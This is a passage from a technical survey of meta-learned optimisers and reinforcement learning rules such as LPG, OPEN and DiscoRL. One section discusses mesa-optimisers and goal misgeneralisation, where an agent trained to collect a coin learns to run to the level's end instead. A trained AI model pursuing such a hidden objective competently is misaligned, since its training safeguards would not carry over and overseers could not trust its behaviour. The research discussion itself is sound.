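With $a = 5/14$ again, the derivative on the task with $h = 1$ is about $-0.64$ after one update and $-0.002$ after ten. On the task with $h = 10$, it is 257 after one update and about 62 billion after ten, so the first task would have almost no effect on an average over the two. The shrinking is harmless here because ten updates nearly solve the $h = 1$ task, but in general a vanishing product means that the early updates have almost no effect on the meta-gradient. With many parameters, the product of Jacobians tends to grow exponentially if the largest factor by which they stretch any direction is usually above 1, and to shrink toward zero if that factor stays below 1.

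An exploding meta-gradient can be correct and still be useless. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues give the example of a loss with two valleys and a learner that uses *momentum*, meaning that each step keeps some of the speed of the last. With low momentum, the learner settles in the first valley. With more momentum, it rolls through into the second, and with even more, it swings between them before stopping in one or the other. After many updates, the final loss as a function of momentum is close to a series of cliffs, and the slope at a cliff edge is little help in deciding whether to raise or lower the momentum. They found similar behaviour in a small network trained for 40 updates with Adam. Learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 produced very different networks, even with every random choice held fixed.

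This doesn't happen everywhere. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, studied a learned optimiser training a small digit classifier. The variance of the meta-gradient grew exponentially with the number of updates at some settings, but only modestly at others. They picked their most jagged example from ten candidates, and the meta-loss was flat and well behaved along many of the random directions they tried.

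### Truncation favours quick early gains

The usual remedy is *truncation*, in which the outer loop differentiates through a short window of updates, then starts the next window from the learner's current state. Memory use depends on the length of the window, the product of Jacobians stays short, and the outer loop can adjust $\eta$ many times during a single run. DiscoRL, for instance, uses windows of 20 updates. However, the gradient for each window omits any effect the rule's updates have on the learner after that window ends.

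A small calculation shows which rules this favours. Suppose a learner uses one step size for two parameters. The first has curvature 1, gradient noise with variance 1, and an expected squared distance of 1 from its best value. The second has curvature 0.01 and no gradient noise, and starts 10 away from its best value. Each initially contributes 0.5 to the expected loss. If the search minimises the loss after only one update, the best step size is about 0.505, which reduces the total from 1 to about 0.75. A step size of 1 would reduce it only to 0.99.

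Repeating the short-sighted choice keeps shrinking the step size, because small steps average out the noise in the first parameter. The second parameter hardly moves, and the loss after 100 updates is about 0.46. If the step size instead stays at 1 for 90 updates and then falls through 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/11, the schedule looks poor for most of the run but finishes with a loss of about 0.12.

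Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed a version of this problem with 1,000 parameters. After 250 updates, the schedule optimised for the whole run reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for the schedule optimised one update ahead. Optimising one update ahead is a disadvantage only when there is both noise and uneven curvature. When they removed the noise, it gave the best schedule.

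Training a real network usually involves both conditions. Wu and colleagues also tuned the initial learning rate and its decay for a digit classifier, over horizons from 100 to 20,000 updates, and then ran every schedule for 20,000 updates. The final training loss was over a thousand times higher under the 100-update schedule than under the 20,000-update one, although the gap in classification error was smaller. Looking ahead on a single batch of data removed the noise but did not help, because the search then chose learning rates so large that training became unstable.

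Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that truncation bias reversed the direction of the search. They started Adam's learning rate close to its best value, but the search moved it away when they computed gradients over short windows. The sum of the truncated gradients was anti-correlated with the true gradient. This bias is not a problem when the learner will take only a few steps, as in MAML's few-example tasks.

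### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid the chain rule altogether. The search draws a random vector $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution, adds a small multiple of it to the meta-parameters, trains a learner with the altered rule and records a single number, the score $F$. Averaging over many draws gives a gradient:

$$\nabla_\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[F(\eta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[F(\eta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big].$$

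The update moves $\eta$ towards perturbations that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Most implementations test each perturbation in both directions, which cancels much of the randomness. In the two-task example from the start of the report, step sizes of 0.30 and 0.40 give average losses of 0.13 and 0.12. The loss falls by 0.01 as the step size increases by 0.1, so the estimated slope at 0.35 is $-0.1$, the same value calculus gives.

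The left-hand side of the formula is the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the score averaged over rules close to $\eta$. The method suits long lifetimes because this averaging smooths out the cliffs, and because the estimate contains no product of Jacobians that could explode as the learner takes more updates. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured the variance of both kinds of gradient estimate while training a learned optimiser. The variance from differentiation was about five orders of magnitude lower than that from evolution strategies at the start of training, but about twenty orders higher by the end, while the variance from evolution strategies stayed constant. They combined the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever had the lower variance at the time.

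The weakness is that a whole training run yields only one number. A random perturbation changes almost all the meta-parameters at once, so the more there are, the more runs it takes to identify which changes helped. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021) gets several updates from each run by updating the meta-parameters after partial stretches of training, as truncation does. It also keeps track of the perturbations already applied to each learner, which removes the truncation bias.

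*Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (Goldie, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OPEN, a learned optimiser that replaces the usual one in PPO and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. As in the LSTM optimiser of 2016, a small recurrent network runs separately on every parameter. It receives the gradient and its recent averages, how far training has gone, how long the agent has been using the current batch of data, how deep in the agent's network the parameter sits, and how inactive the neuron it feeds has become. The last input is included because neurons that become inactive during reinforcement learning tend to stay inactive, and the agent gradually loses its ability to learn. OPEN can also add random noise to the part of the agent that chooses actions, in an amount set by the recurrent network.

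The outer loop scored each candidate only on the agent's return at the end of training. For Asterix, one of four simplified Atari games, the search ran for about 350 generations of 64 candidates, or more than 22,000 agents, each trained for 10 million steps. Finding an optimiser for one environment took 16 to 32 days of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU), and finding one for all four games took about 60 days.

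When Goldie, Lu and colleagues meta-trained and tested OPEN on one environment at a time, it clearly beat every other optimiser in three of the four games. On a simulated walking robot, it performed about as well as the hand-designed optimisers. Agents trained with OPEN often started slowly and overtook the others later, and meta-training over a short window would have selected against this behaviour.

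The version for all four games was the only learned optimiser with a higher combined score than Adam. It roughly doubled Adam's score on Asterix but fell slightly short of it on Freeway and Space Invaders. The search had measured performance on each game relative to Adam's, which favoured improvements on games where Adam was weak. Another version, meta-trained on small grid worlds, also worked on Craftax-Classic, a survival game with quite different dynamics. There it did much better than Adam tuned on the same grid worlds and only slightly worse than Adam tuned on Craftax itself. The main results all come from a single meta-training run per setting, because repeating the runs would have cost too much.

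Evolution can also find rules that meta-gradients miss. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) gave learned rules information about how much of the agent's lifetime remained. The rules shifted from optimism early in training to pessimism later, and evolutionary search was critical to finding rules that used this information well.

### Learned optimisers for large networks

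Outside reinforcement learning, researchers have aimed for an optimiser that works on any network. The largest attempt, VeLO, used 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips. It improved on Adam for many problems, but according to *Celo2* (2026) the gains did not carry over to language models with billions of parameters. Celo2 is a simpler learned optimiser that needs only a few GPU-hours of meta-training. It outperformed VeLO on large tasks and could train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

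*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) used longer runs to meta-train the learned optimiser Celo2 on four small image tasks, with a network that had one layer of 32 units. This made Celo2 considerably better at training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens (word fragments), but Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser, still reached the lowest loss.

Meta-training on a short horizon may do less harm than Wu and colleagues expected. They thought a rule trained this way would probably fail on a much longer horizon unless something corrected the bias. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) reported an optimiser whose meta-training covered only 160 updates, but which then trained language models for 100,000. It also beat Adam on a small image model. The optimiser builds its updates by recombining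 stored past gradients, which may make it less likely to learn behaviour that helps only early in a run. That would be consistent with OPEN and LPG, where the choice of inputs strongly affected what could transfer. The result shows that a rule meta-trained on a short horizon can still work on a much longer one, but a longer meta-training horizon might have produced a better rule.

### Searching over formulas and code

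Gradient descent can't adjust the structure of a rule written as a formula or a program, because that structure is discrete. The search has to propose whole candidates, test them and keep the best. Classical symbolic evolution generates candidates by editing a formula at random, and most of them are useless. The search that found Lion, a simple and widely tested optimiser, evaluated 30,000 functions in one run, even though it started from hand-designed ones. Running that many tests is practical when each takes seconds, but in reinforcement learning every test requires training agents in a simulator.

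A language model proposes better candidates, so tens or hundreds may be enough. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, used one to search for complete update rules. Each candidate is code that computes a loss, together with any extra networks it needs. The agent's own network and the optimiser stay the same. In 65% of cases the language model rewrites one coherent part of an existing rule, and in the rest it combines two existing rules. The search is more likely to pair rules that score well but have different code, since otherwise it would keep combining near copies of the same rule.

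They also banned the standard ingredients of reinforcement learning to see whether the search would find anything else. A candidate could not train a separate network to judge the agent's actions, or learn value estimates from other value estimates, as most successful algorithms do.

Sygkounas and colleagues measured each candidate rule's fitness by training it five times in each of five environments, then rescaling and averaging the best returns from each run. A generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, and each search ran for ten generations. GPT-5.2 produced rules with fitness between 0.65 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude 4.5 Opus's rules reached only 0.37 to 0.47, and the researchers did not develop them further. They then had a language model suggest sensible ranges for the numerical constants in the two best rules, and tuned the constants by random sampling.

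The table compares the better of these two rules with the best of four hand-designed algorithms (PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC), not all of which apply in every case. Higher scores are better in every row, even when they are negative.

| Environment | Used in the search | Best hand-designed | Best evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | yes | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | yes | 250.1 | 260.6 |
| MountainCar | yes | -128.1 | -105.8 |
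| Acrobot | yes | -61.9 | -78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | yes | 4,988.5 | 2,407.9 |
| Reacher | no | -2.05 | -2.67 |
| Swimmer | no | 95.0 | 247.5 |
| Inverted Pendulum | no | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | no | 4,595.3 | 1,603.8 |
| Pusher | no | -25.5 | -27.2 |

The evolved rules do better in three environments, equally well in two and worse in five, sometimes much worse. This is respectable for rules that did not have the field's main tools. The Swimmer result is striking because the search never used that environment. However, the final tuning covered all ten environments, so the five that were new to the search are not a pure test of transfer.

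The scores are also peak returns, which the agents often failed to hold in most environments. The search did not select against this because its fitness measure used only the best return in each run. When Sygkounas and colleagues put a learned value estimate, one of the banned ingredients, back into the better-known of the two rules, its peaks dropped in all three environments they tested, but results varied less between runs.

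That rule, CG-FPD, learns a model of the environment, uses it to plan a few steps ahead and trains the agent to imitate the plans. Sygkounas and colleagues say the search recombined existing mechanisms and did not find fundamentally new kinds of update, which they attribute partly to the limits of the language model. One possible response is to train the language model during the search. *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs* does this with reinforcement learning, so the language model learns from the scores of earlier candidates. AlphaEvolve also uses a language model to edit code and automatic tests to select the results.

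### Cost and interpretability compared

Most papers compare a learned rule only with hand-designed ones, so it is hard to tell which search method works best. In 2025, Goldie and colleagues compared several methods on the same learned components, including OPEN. They evolved a neural network, asked a language model for code, and tried *distillation*, in which a new network or formula learns to imitate a rule that the search has already found. Distillation uses made-up inputs, so it needs no further training of agents. The team summarised the trade-offs as follows, rating interpretability by their own judgement.

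| Method | Agent training needed | Search time | Speed of the finished rule | Interpretability | Handles complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | high | slow | slow | bad | best |
| Distilled to a network of the same size | no extra | slow | slow | bad | good |
| Distilled to a smaller network | no extra | medium | medium | bad | good |
| Distilled to a formula | no extra | medium to slow | fast | medium | bad |
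| Code from a language model | low | fast | fast | good | medium |

Distilling a rule into a fresh network of the same size sometimes made it generalise better, probably because the copy smooths out some of the original's quirks. Distillation did not fix bad rules, and it failed for the recurrent version of OPEN, which has to run for thousands of updates. The formula search worked poorly with more than a few inputs, and some of the optimisers it found produced numerical errors in new environments, although other researchers had suggested that simple formulas should transfer better. Formula search may suit rules that many units share, where each unit receives only a few local signals.

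The language model did best where the inputs were few and familiar. For a plain optimiser whose only inputs were parameters, gradients and momentum, its code was by far the strongest option on both old and new environments. It also needed a good algorithm to start from, and Goldie and colleagues could not use it on the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) because nothing in the literature resembled LPG's vector of learned predictions closely enough.

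They recommend a language model when a decent starting algorithm exists and the user can tune its settings in the new environment, and an evolved network when the rule has to combine many inputs. The second recommendation may already be out of date. Much of the evidence against code comes from their use of o3-mini, a language model released in early 2025, which failed to use OPEN's extra inputs.

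### Networks that learn in context

When a network learns in context, meta-gradients flow back through its activations rather than through a series of weight updates. The difficulty is that the network can memorise the training tasks instead of learning from the examples it is given.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, studied when this happens. They used a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, which can use everything earlier in its input. To get enough tasks, they scrambled the pixels of a standard set of handwritten digits with a random linear transformation and shuffled the ten labels. Each combination counts as a new task. A scrambled digit looks like noise, so the network can't recognise it by shape and has to learn from the examples which patterns go with which labels.

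The network $f_\eta$ reads a sequence of examples and predicts each label from the examples before it. Training minimises the total loss over the sequence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{j} \ell\big(f_\eta(D_{1:j-1},\, x_j),\; y_j\big)\Big].$$

As Kirsch and colleagues increased the number of training tasks, the trained network's behaviour went through three phases. With few tasks, it memorised them all and did as well on the first example of a sequence as on the last. With more tasks, it used the early examples to identify which training task it was facing, so it improved along the sequence, but only on those tasks. With about 8,000 or more tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on tasks it had never seen, including scrambled pictures of clothing. Under the definition Kirsch later used in the thesis, the second phase already looks like learning on familiar tasks, so it is important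 to test on unfamiliar ones too.

The network trained only on scrambled digits. Given 99 examples of a new task, it classified the hundredth correctly 74% of the time for digits and 62% for clothing. Ordinary gradient descent, making one update per example, reached 70% and 51%. On a set of colour photographs with ten classes, the network reached only 19%, but this rose to about 45% when it received features from an existing image network instead of raw pixels.

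The size of a network's memory predicted its success better than its number of parameters, because the memory has to hold everything the network learns from the examples. An LSTM, whose memory is much smaller, reached 25% on digits. During training, the loss could plateau for about 35,000 steps before dropping sharply. Keeping the labels unshuffled in part of each batch removed the plateau, apparently because the network could start by memorising something easy. The network still generalised afterwards.

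Real datasets can also provide variety. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) trains a transformer on several small collections from different domains, so that researchers can control what it has seen. Whatever the tasks, this kind of learner cannot yet replace gradient descent for large jobs, because ordinary training may involve millions of examples and a transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

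### Whether the learned learner shares the outer objective

MAML's inner loop follows the gradient of a loss that a person wrote, but a network that learns in context has no such loss. If the network works by searching for good answers, it must have some standard for what counts as good. The outer loop selects networks only by how well their behaviour scores on the meta-training tasks, so it doesn't specify that standard.

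Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this a question for AI safety in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They distinguish a system that has been optimised from one that optimises for something itself. An image classifier, for example, is produced by optimisation but doesn't normally run a search of its own. When training does produce a network that runs its own search, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser* and the training process the *base optimiser*. They ask when this will happen and what objective the mesa-optimiser will have. They worry that this objective might agree with the base optimiser's on every training task but differ elsewhere, so that the safety properties of the training process do not carry over to the network. A capable system could then pursue the wrong goal competently, which is worse than failing.

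There is good evidence that training can produce networks that contain optimisers. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained small, simplified transformers on regression problems and found that their predictions closely matched those of gradient descent on the examples in the input, though nobody had built that procedure in. The three phases that Kirsch and colleagues found suggest that a wide range of tasks encourages networks to develop such procedures, because memorising stops being practical. But the learner in the regression experiment reduced the same error that its training measured, so its objective was the intended one.

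In another experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still play the game well, but it had learned a goal that only coincided with the reward during training. This doesn't show that the agent was searching over plans, because it may just have learned to run right and jump over obstacles. Neither experiment therefore shows everything Hubinger and colleagues described, which is an internal search aimed at an objective of its own.

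Researchers disagree about how likely this combination is. Some expect it because many objectives besides the intended one fit the training tasks, so training will probably produce one of those instead. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that networks always overfit, because most functions that fit the training data do badly on other data. In practice, networks usually generalise. Their reply weakens the counting argument, but it does not guarantee that any particular network will learn the intended objective. The agent trained to collect coins also generalised, but it headed for the end of the level rather than the coin.

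## DiscoRL: a discovered reinforcement learning rule tested against hand-designed ones

Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect from a given state. A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, makes an action more likely if the return is higher than this estimate and less likely if it is lower. Earlier projects that meta-learned an update rule kept the value function, but Oh and colleagues removed it when they built the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) in 2020, to see whether the outer loop would produce a replacement.

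### What the Learned Policy Gradient learned to predict

For each state, an LPG agent outputs its action probabilities $\pi(a|s)$ and a vector $y(s)$ of 30 numbers that add up to one. At first the vector means nothing. After every 20 steps of play, the rule, an LSTM, works through those steps from last to first, so that later events can affect how it treats earlier ones. For each step it outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent changes its parameters $w$ in the direction

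$$\Delta w \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a|s) - \alpha_y \nabla_w D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_w(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\big].$$

The first term makes the chosen action more likely when $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. A2C would use the return minus the value estimate in place of $\hat\pi$. The second term pulls $y$ towards its target, with a strength set by $\alpha_y$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

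This is hard to meta-train because $y$ has no effect on behaviour until $\hat\pi$ starts to depend on it. Long delays also make meta-training harder, since episodes could last 2,000 steps and the rule processed only 20 at once. Information about rewards beyond those 20 steps can reach earlier states only through *bootstrapping*, which trains a prediction partly on later predictions.

The training worlds were five versions of each of three toy problems. Two of the problems are grid worlds where the agent collects objects worth 1 and avoids objects worth -1, some of which can end the episode. In one, the objects start in the same places every episode, while in the other they start in new places. The third problem is a chain of choices in which only the first choice matters, and its reward of 1 or -1 arrives at the end. Most of these worlds were so small that the agent was a lookup table rather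 than a neural network. The team ran 960 agents in parallel for about ten billion steps in total.

LPG beat A2C on most of the training worlds. The outer loop used an ordinary policy gradient, so the discovered rule worked better on these problems than the kind of algorithm used to find it. When Oh and colleagues supplied a standard value function and let the outer loop learn only how to use it, the resulting rule was much worse than LPG and not clearly better than A2C. That version was easier to meta-train, though. LPG became unstable if they removed any one of several aids, such as the penalty on large targets.

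To see what $y$ had come to represent, the researchers fixed an agent's policy in a new grid world and let the rule train only the predictions. Some of the 30 numbers in $y$ became large near rewards and then spread to neighbouring squares, much as value estimates do. A small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as well as from a standard value estimate at the discount factor in use, 0.995. It could also recover values at lower discount factors, where the standard estimate did poorly. This means $y$ carried some information about how soon rewards would come, which a single value can't show. At a discount factor of 0.995, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away has the same value as an immediate reward of 0.61, but at 0.9 the distant reward is worth almost nothing, so the two can be told apart.

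LPG's agents scored above the human level in 14 Atari games. LPG was behind A2C overall but ahead in a few games, such as Tutankham. It learned Breakout slowly and got stuck early on Yars' Revenge. Atari results improved quickly as the team added toy environments, and the chains with delayed rewards helped a lot. In 2023, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues addressed the remaining gap by studying how the choice of training environments affects transfer. Their method, GROOVE, adapts the grid worlds during meta-training according to how far the rule trails a reference algorithm.

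### The five outputs of a DiscoRL agent

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the toy worlds with the Atari games and gave the DiscoRL agent more outputs, five in total, for the rule to use.

| Output | What it represents | Source of its target |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi(s)$ | action probabilities | the meta-network |
| $y(s)$ | predictions about the state, with no preset meaning | the meta-network |
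| $z(s,a)$ | predictions about taking action $a$, with no preset meaning | the meta-network |
| $q(s,a)$ | expected future reward after action $a$ | Retrace, a hand-designed formula |
| $p(s,a)$ | the policy at the next step, if the agent takes action $a$ | the agent's actual next policy |

The vectors without a preset meaning have 600 numbers each, compared with 30 in LPG. The learned rule, called the *meta-network*, has two recurrent parts. One works backwards through a short stretch of experience, as in LPG. The other keeps a memory across updates throughout the agent's life, so the rule can treat the same experience differently depending on how learning has gone so far.

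The agent then reduces the loss

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi, \pi_w) + D(\hat y, y_w) + D(\hat z, z_w) + L_{\text{aux}}\big],$$

where $D$ is a KL-type distance and $L_{\text{aux}}$ covers $q$ and $p$. If an agent goes left with probability 0.5 and the meta-network sets a target of 0.8, a gradient step raises the agent's internal score for going left in proportion to the difference, 0.3. LPG's rule only pushes the chosen action up or down, whereas DiscoRL's specifies a probability for every action.

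Retrace (2016) works out the target for $q$ from stored experience, some of which comes from older versions of the agent:

$$\hat q_t = r_t + \gamma\big[v_{t+1} + c_{t+1}(\hat q_{t+1} - q_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $v_{t+1}$ is the value of the next state under the current policy, and the coefficient $c_{t+1}$ lies between 0 and 1. If the current policy would rarely take the stored action, $c_{t+1}$ is small, and the target depends mainly on the next reward and the agent's own estimate, and less on what happened later under the policy that generated the data.

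### Why the rule sets targets instead of a loss

Some earlier methods had the learned part output a single number for the agent to reduce. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Oh and colleagues argue that targets can express strictly more than a single number can. A two-state example shows why.

Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward on the way and no discounting. The agent currently values A at 1 and B at 0, and 0 is correct for B. Bootstrapping uses B's value as the target for A, so A's value falls and B's stays where it is. A natural loss for the same purpose would be $\tfrac12(v_A - v_B)^2$, but a gradient step on it lowers A and raises B by the same amount, which makes B's value wrong. No other smooth loss reproduces bootstrapping either, because mixed second derivatives are equal:

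$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial v_A\, \partial v_B} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial v_B\, \partial v_A}.$$

When updates follow the gradient of a loss, if B's value affects the update to A, then A's value must affect the update to B equally strongly. Bootstrapping doesn't have this symmetry, so hand-written algorithms treat B's value as a constant, which amounts to using a target. Targets can also produce any update that a loss can. With a squared distance, setting each target to the current output minus the loss's gradient produces exactly the same step as the loss.

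Setting targets for outputs also lets the same rule train very different agents. Like LPG, the meta-network receives the agent's outputs and rewards, and a signal when an episode ends, but not the screen image or the agent's weights. Backpropagation then computes how to change the weights to bring the outputs closer to their targets, whatever the network's architecture. Oh and colleagues trained large networks that process images this way, and Gaspard later used Disco103 on agents with two layers of 64 units that received a short list of numbers. However, the rule may still set poor targets in an unfamiliar environment.

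### Discovery on 57 games

Each agent in the population plays its own game and learns under the shared meta-network. The outer loop uses the meta-gradient described earlier. It differentiates through a sliding window of 20 updates and uses a policy gradient to estimate how the resulting change in the agent would affect its return. It then averages these estimates across the population and uses the average to adjust the meta-network.

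Agents restart with new random weights after a lifetime of 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps. Without resets, the outer loop would soon test the rule only on experienced agents, even though every agent that later uses the rule starts untrained. But resets do not remove truncation bias.

Even 20 updates take a lot of memory when the agent is a large network. Each update contains a gradient, so the program has to compute the gradient of a gradient, and standard software stores the intermediate results of both passes. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this storage in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. The matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, so multiplying it by a vector gives the same numbers from either side, and one of the two products can be computed forwards without storing the inner backward pass. In a representative setting, this cut the memory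 in active use by up to 95% and running time by 25%, and the gradients stayed exact. DiscoRL used this method and several other ways of saving memory.

Meta-training the first rule, Disco57, used 128 agents and 1,024 of Google's TPUv3 cores for 64 hours. The best rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in all. That is about as much experience as three standard Atari experiments, which each run for 200 million steps per game. Three experiments would be very few for a person designing an algorithm by hand, but this count leaves out any that the team ran while designing the meta-network.

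### Results on Atari and beyond

Researchers usually rescale Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest, so that a few huge scores don't dominate. For eight games with scores of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 100, the ordinary mean is about 15 but the interquartile mean is 2.5.

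Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on the 57 Atari games, higher than the published hand-designed rules it was compared with. It also needed less computing time than MuZero, a leading algorithm that plans with a learned model of the game. The interquartile mean drops the bottom quarter of scores, so it barely reflects Disco57's worst games. The outer loop also used these same games to find the rule. That gave Disco57 an advantage, partly offset by the years researchers have spent improving hand-designed algorithms on Atari, so unfamiliar environments are a better test.

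For those tests, Oh and colleagues froze the rule and used it to train new agents from scratch. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, Disco57 beat the published methods in the comparison. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game, and reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, without hand-made subtasks or extra rewards to make the game easier to learn. These games have very different observations and actions from Atari. The rule also worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than those in the search.

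The team then added the 16 ProcGen games and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, and meta-trained a second rule on all 103 environments. This rule, Disco103, did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark reported. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban were not among the 103 environments, so its gains there can't be explained by meta-training on those benchmarks.

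Disco103 also had almost twice as much computation as Disco57, with 2,048 cores for 60 hours, so the wider range of environments may not explain the whole improvement. In another experiment, the team kept the number of environments at 57, as for Disco57, but used grid worlds, and the resulting rule was much weaker. LPG had shown that a rule meta-trained on simple problems can work on Atari to some extent, but DiscoRL's best results depended on complex environments.

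### What the predictions and the memory do

The discovered predictions seem to contain information that the policy and value function do not. They often spike shortly before important events, such as large rewards. They also carry information about the policy's future *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. The parts of the screen that most affect these predictions differ from those that most affect the policy or the value function.

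These findings are correlations, and a signal that rises before a large reward could be useful for several reasons. The evidence that the rule bootstraps is stronger. When the team altered the agent's future predictions, the targets for the present changed considerably. The meta-network therefore uses later predictions to train earlier ones, as LPG did, although nobody programmed it to. The analysis covered Disco57, so some of it may not apply to Disco103.

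Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied the memory that Disco103 keeps throughout an agent's life. Luo mainly used Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling object, and multiplied every reward by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000. Disco103 trained good agents across the whole range with its memory intact, but only from 1 to 1,000 when Luo reset the memory to zero after every update. The memory therefore helps the rule handle very small rewards, at least in Catch. In a simplified version of Breakout, the rule handled all five reward scales Luo tried, with or without the memory.

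Luo also gave new learners a memory taken from another learner and scored them on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. When rewards were tiny and the memory came from a learner with huge rewards, agents scored 0.53 if the memory could keep changing and 0.02 if Luo restored the borrowed memory after every update. With a fixed memory from a learner whose rewards were equally tiny, they scored 0.93, so a fixed memory was not harmful in itself.

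### Independent tests in 2026

Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025) provides Disco103's weights, so anyone can test the finished rule without repeating the search that produced it. It also includes code for training agents and meta-training new rules. Its only ready-made environments are two versions of Catch, and the company doesn't plan to maintain the code actively. The forum post *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule* offers a version for PyTorch, another widely used programming library.

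Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that became well known in 2015 for playing Atari. The table gives average returns for five agents per game after 4 million steps. Higher is better in every row.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | -97 | -82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

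DQN did better on four of the six tasks, and Disco103's lead on Seaquest is small compared with the differences between individual agents. This doesn't contradict the original results, because Gaspard's agents were small, trained for much less time than the originals, and received the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen image. DQN also used its highest-valued action in the final evaluation, while Disco103's agents picked actions at random according to the probabilities they assigned them. The results show that a rule can do very well in large experiments without being the best choice for small ones.

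Luo's comparisons were similarly mixed. In a version of Catch that never resets, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77, but on a tracking task Disco103 scored 0.73 and DQN 0.96. Disco103 had no clear advantage in exploration. In DeepSea, a grid where the agent finds the reward only by making a long series of correct moves, Disco103, A2C and DQN all solved most runs at a depth of 12 and became unreliable at greater depths.

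One of Luo's experiments shows that a comparison between learning rules can mislead when one trains on more outdated data than the other. Luo reversed the controls halfway through training in Catch, and Disco103 appeared to recover much better than DQN. This was mostly because DQN was still training on up to 100,000 stored steps, many from before the change. When Luo reduced DQN's store to about 29,000 steps, the same size as Disco103's, DQN came out slightly ahead. Clearing the store at the moment of the change put DQN further ahead.

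Luo also tried to train agents on the full Atari version of Pong, but none of the 30 runs improved on its starting score by even two points. After a million steps, the first layer of the network was completely inactive on all 18 test images, so the network or the training settings may have caused the failure, rather than the rule. The runs were far shorter than the 200 million steps of a standard Atari experiment, so they are weak evidence about the published results.

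Gaspard's own discovery run tested the search procedure as well as a finished rule. It used 225 million steps, less than 1% of the experience used to discover Disco57, and about 616 GPU hours. The resulting rule beat its random starting point on all 26 evaluation games. On four generated games that were new to it, its agents closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. The procedure can therefore produce a working rule with little experience and compute, at least for simple games. However, DQN still did better on most of the games and on all six human-designed tasks.

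### How much the machine discovered

People chose the agent's five outputs, the distance measures in the loss, the structure of the meta-network and the algorithm that the outer loop used to improve it. They also chose the games, and used existing game scores as rewards. The value function came with the Retrace formula and with a hand-designed way of compressing large numbers:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\big) + 0.001x.$$

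This transformation turns a value of 10,000 into about 109, which makes it easier to use one network design for games with very different scores. Unlike LPG, DiscoRL has a value function, so its results don't show that an outer loop can reach this level of performance without one.

As with LPG, the user still has to choose a learning rate. On a larger version of Catch, Luo found that Disco103 with a learning rate of 0.01 reached its own target level after about 133,000 steps and finished with a score of 0.974. With a learning rate of 0.0003, it took about 500,000 steps to get there but finished at 0.995.

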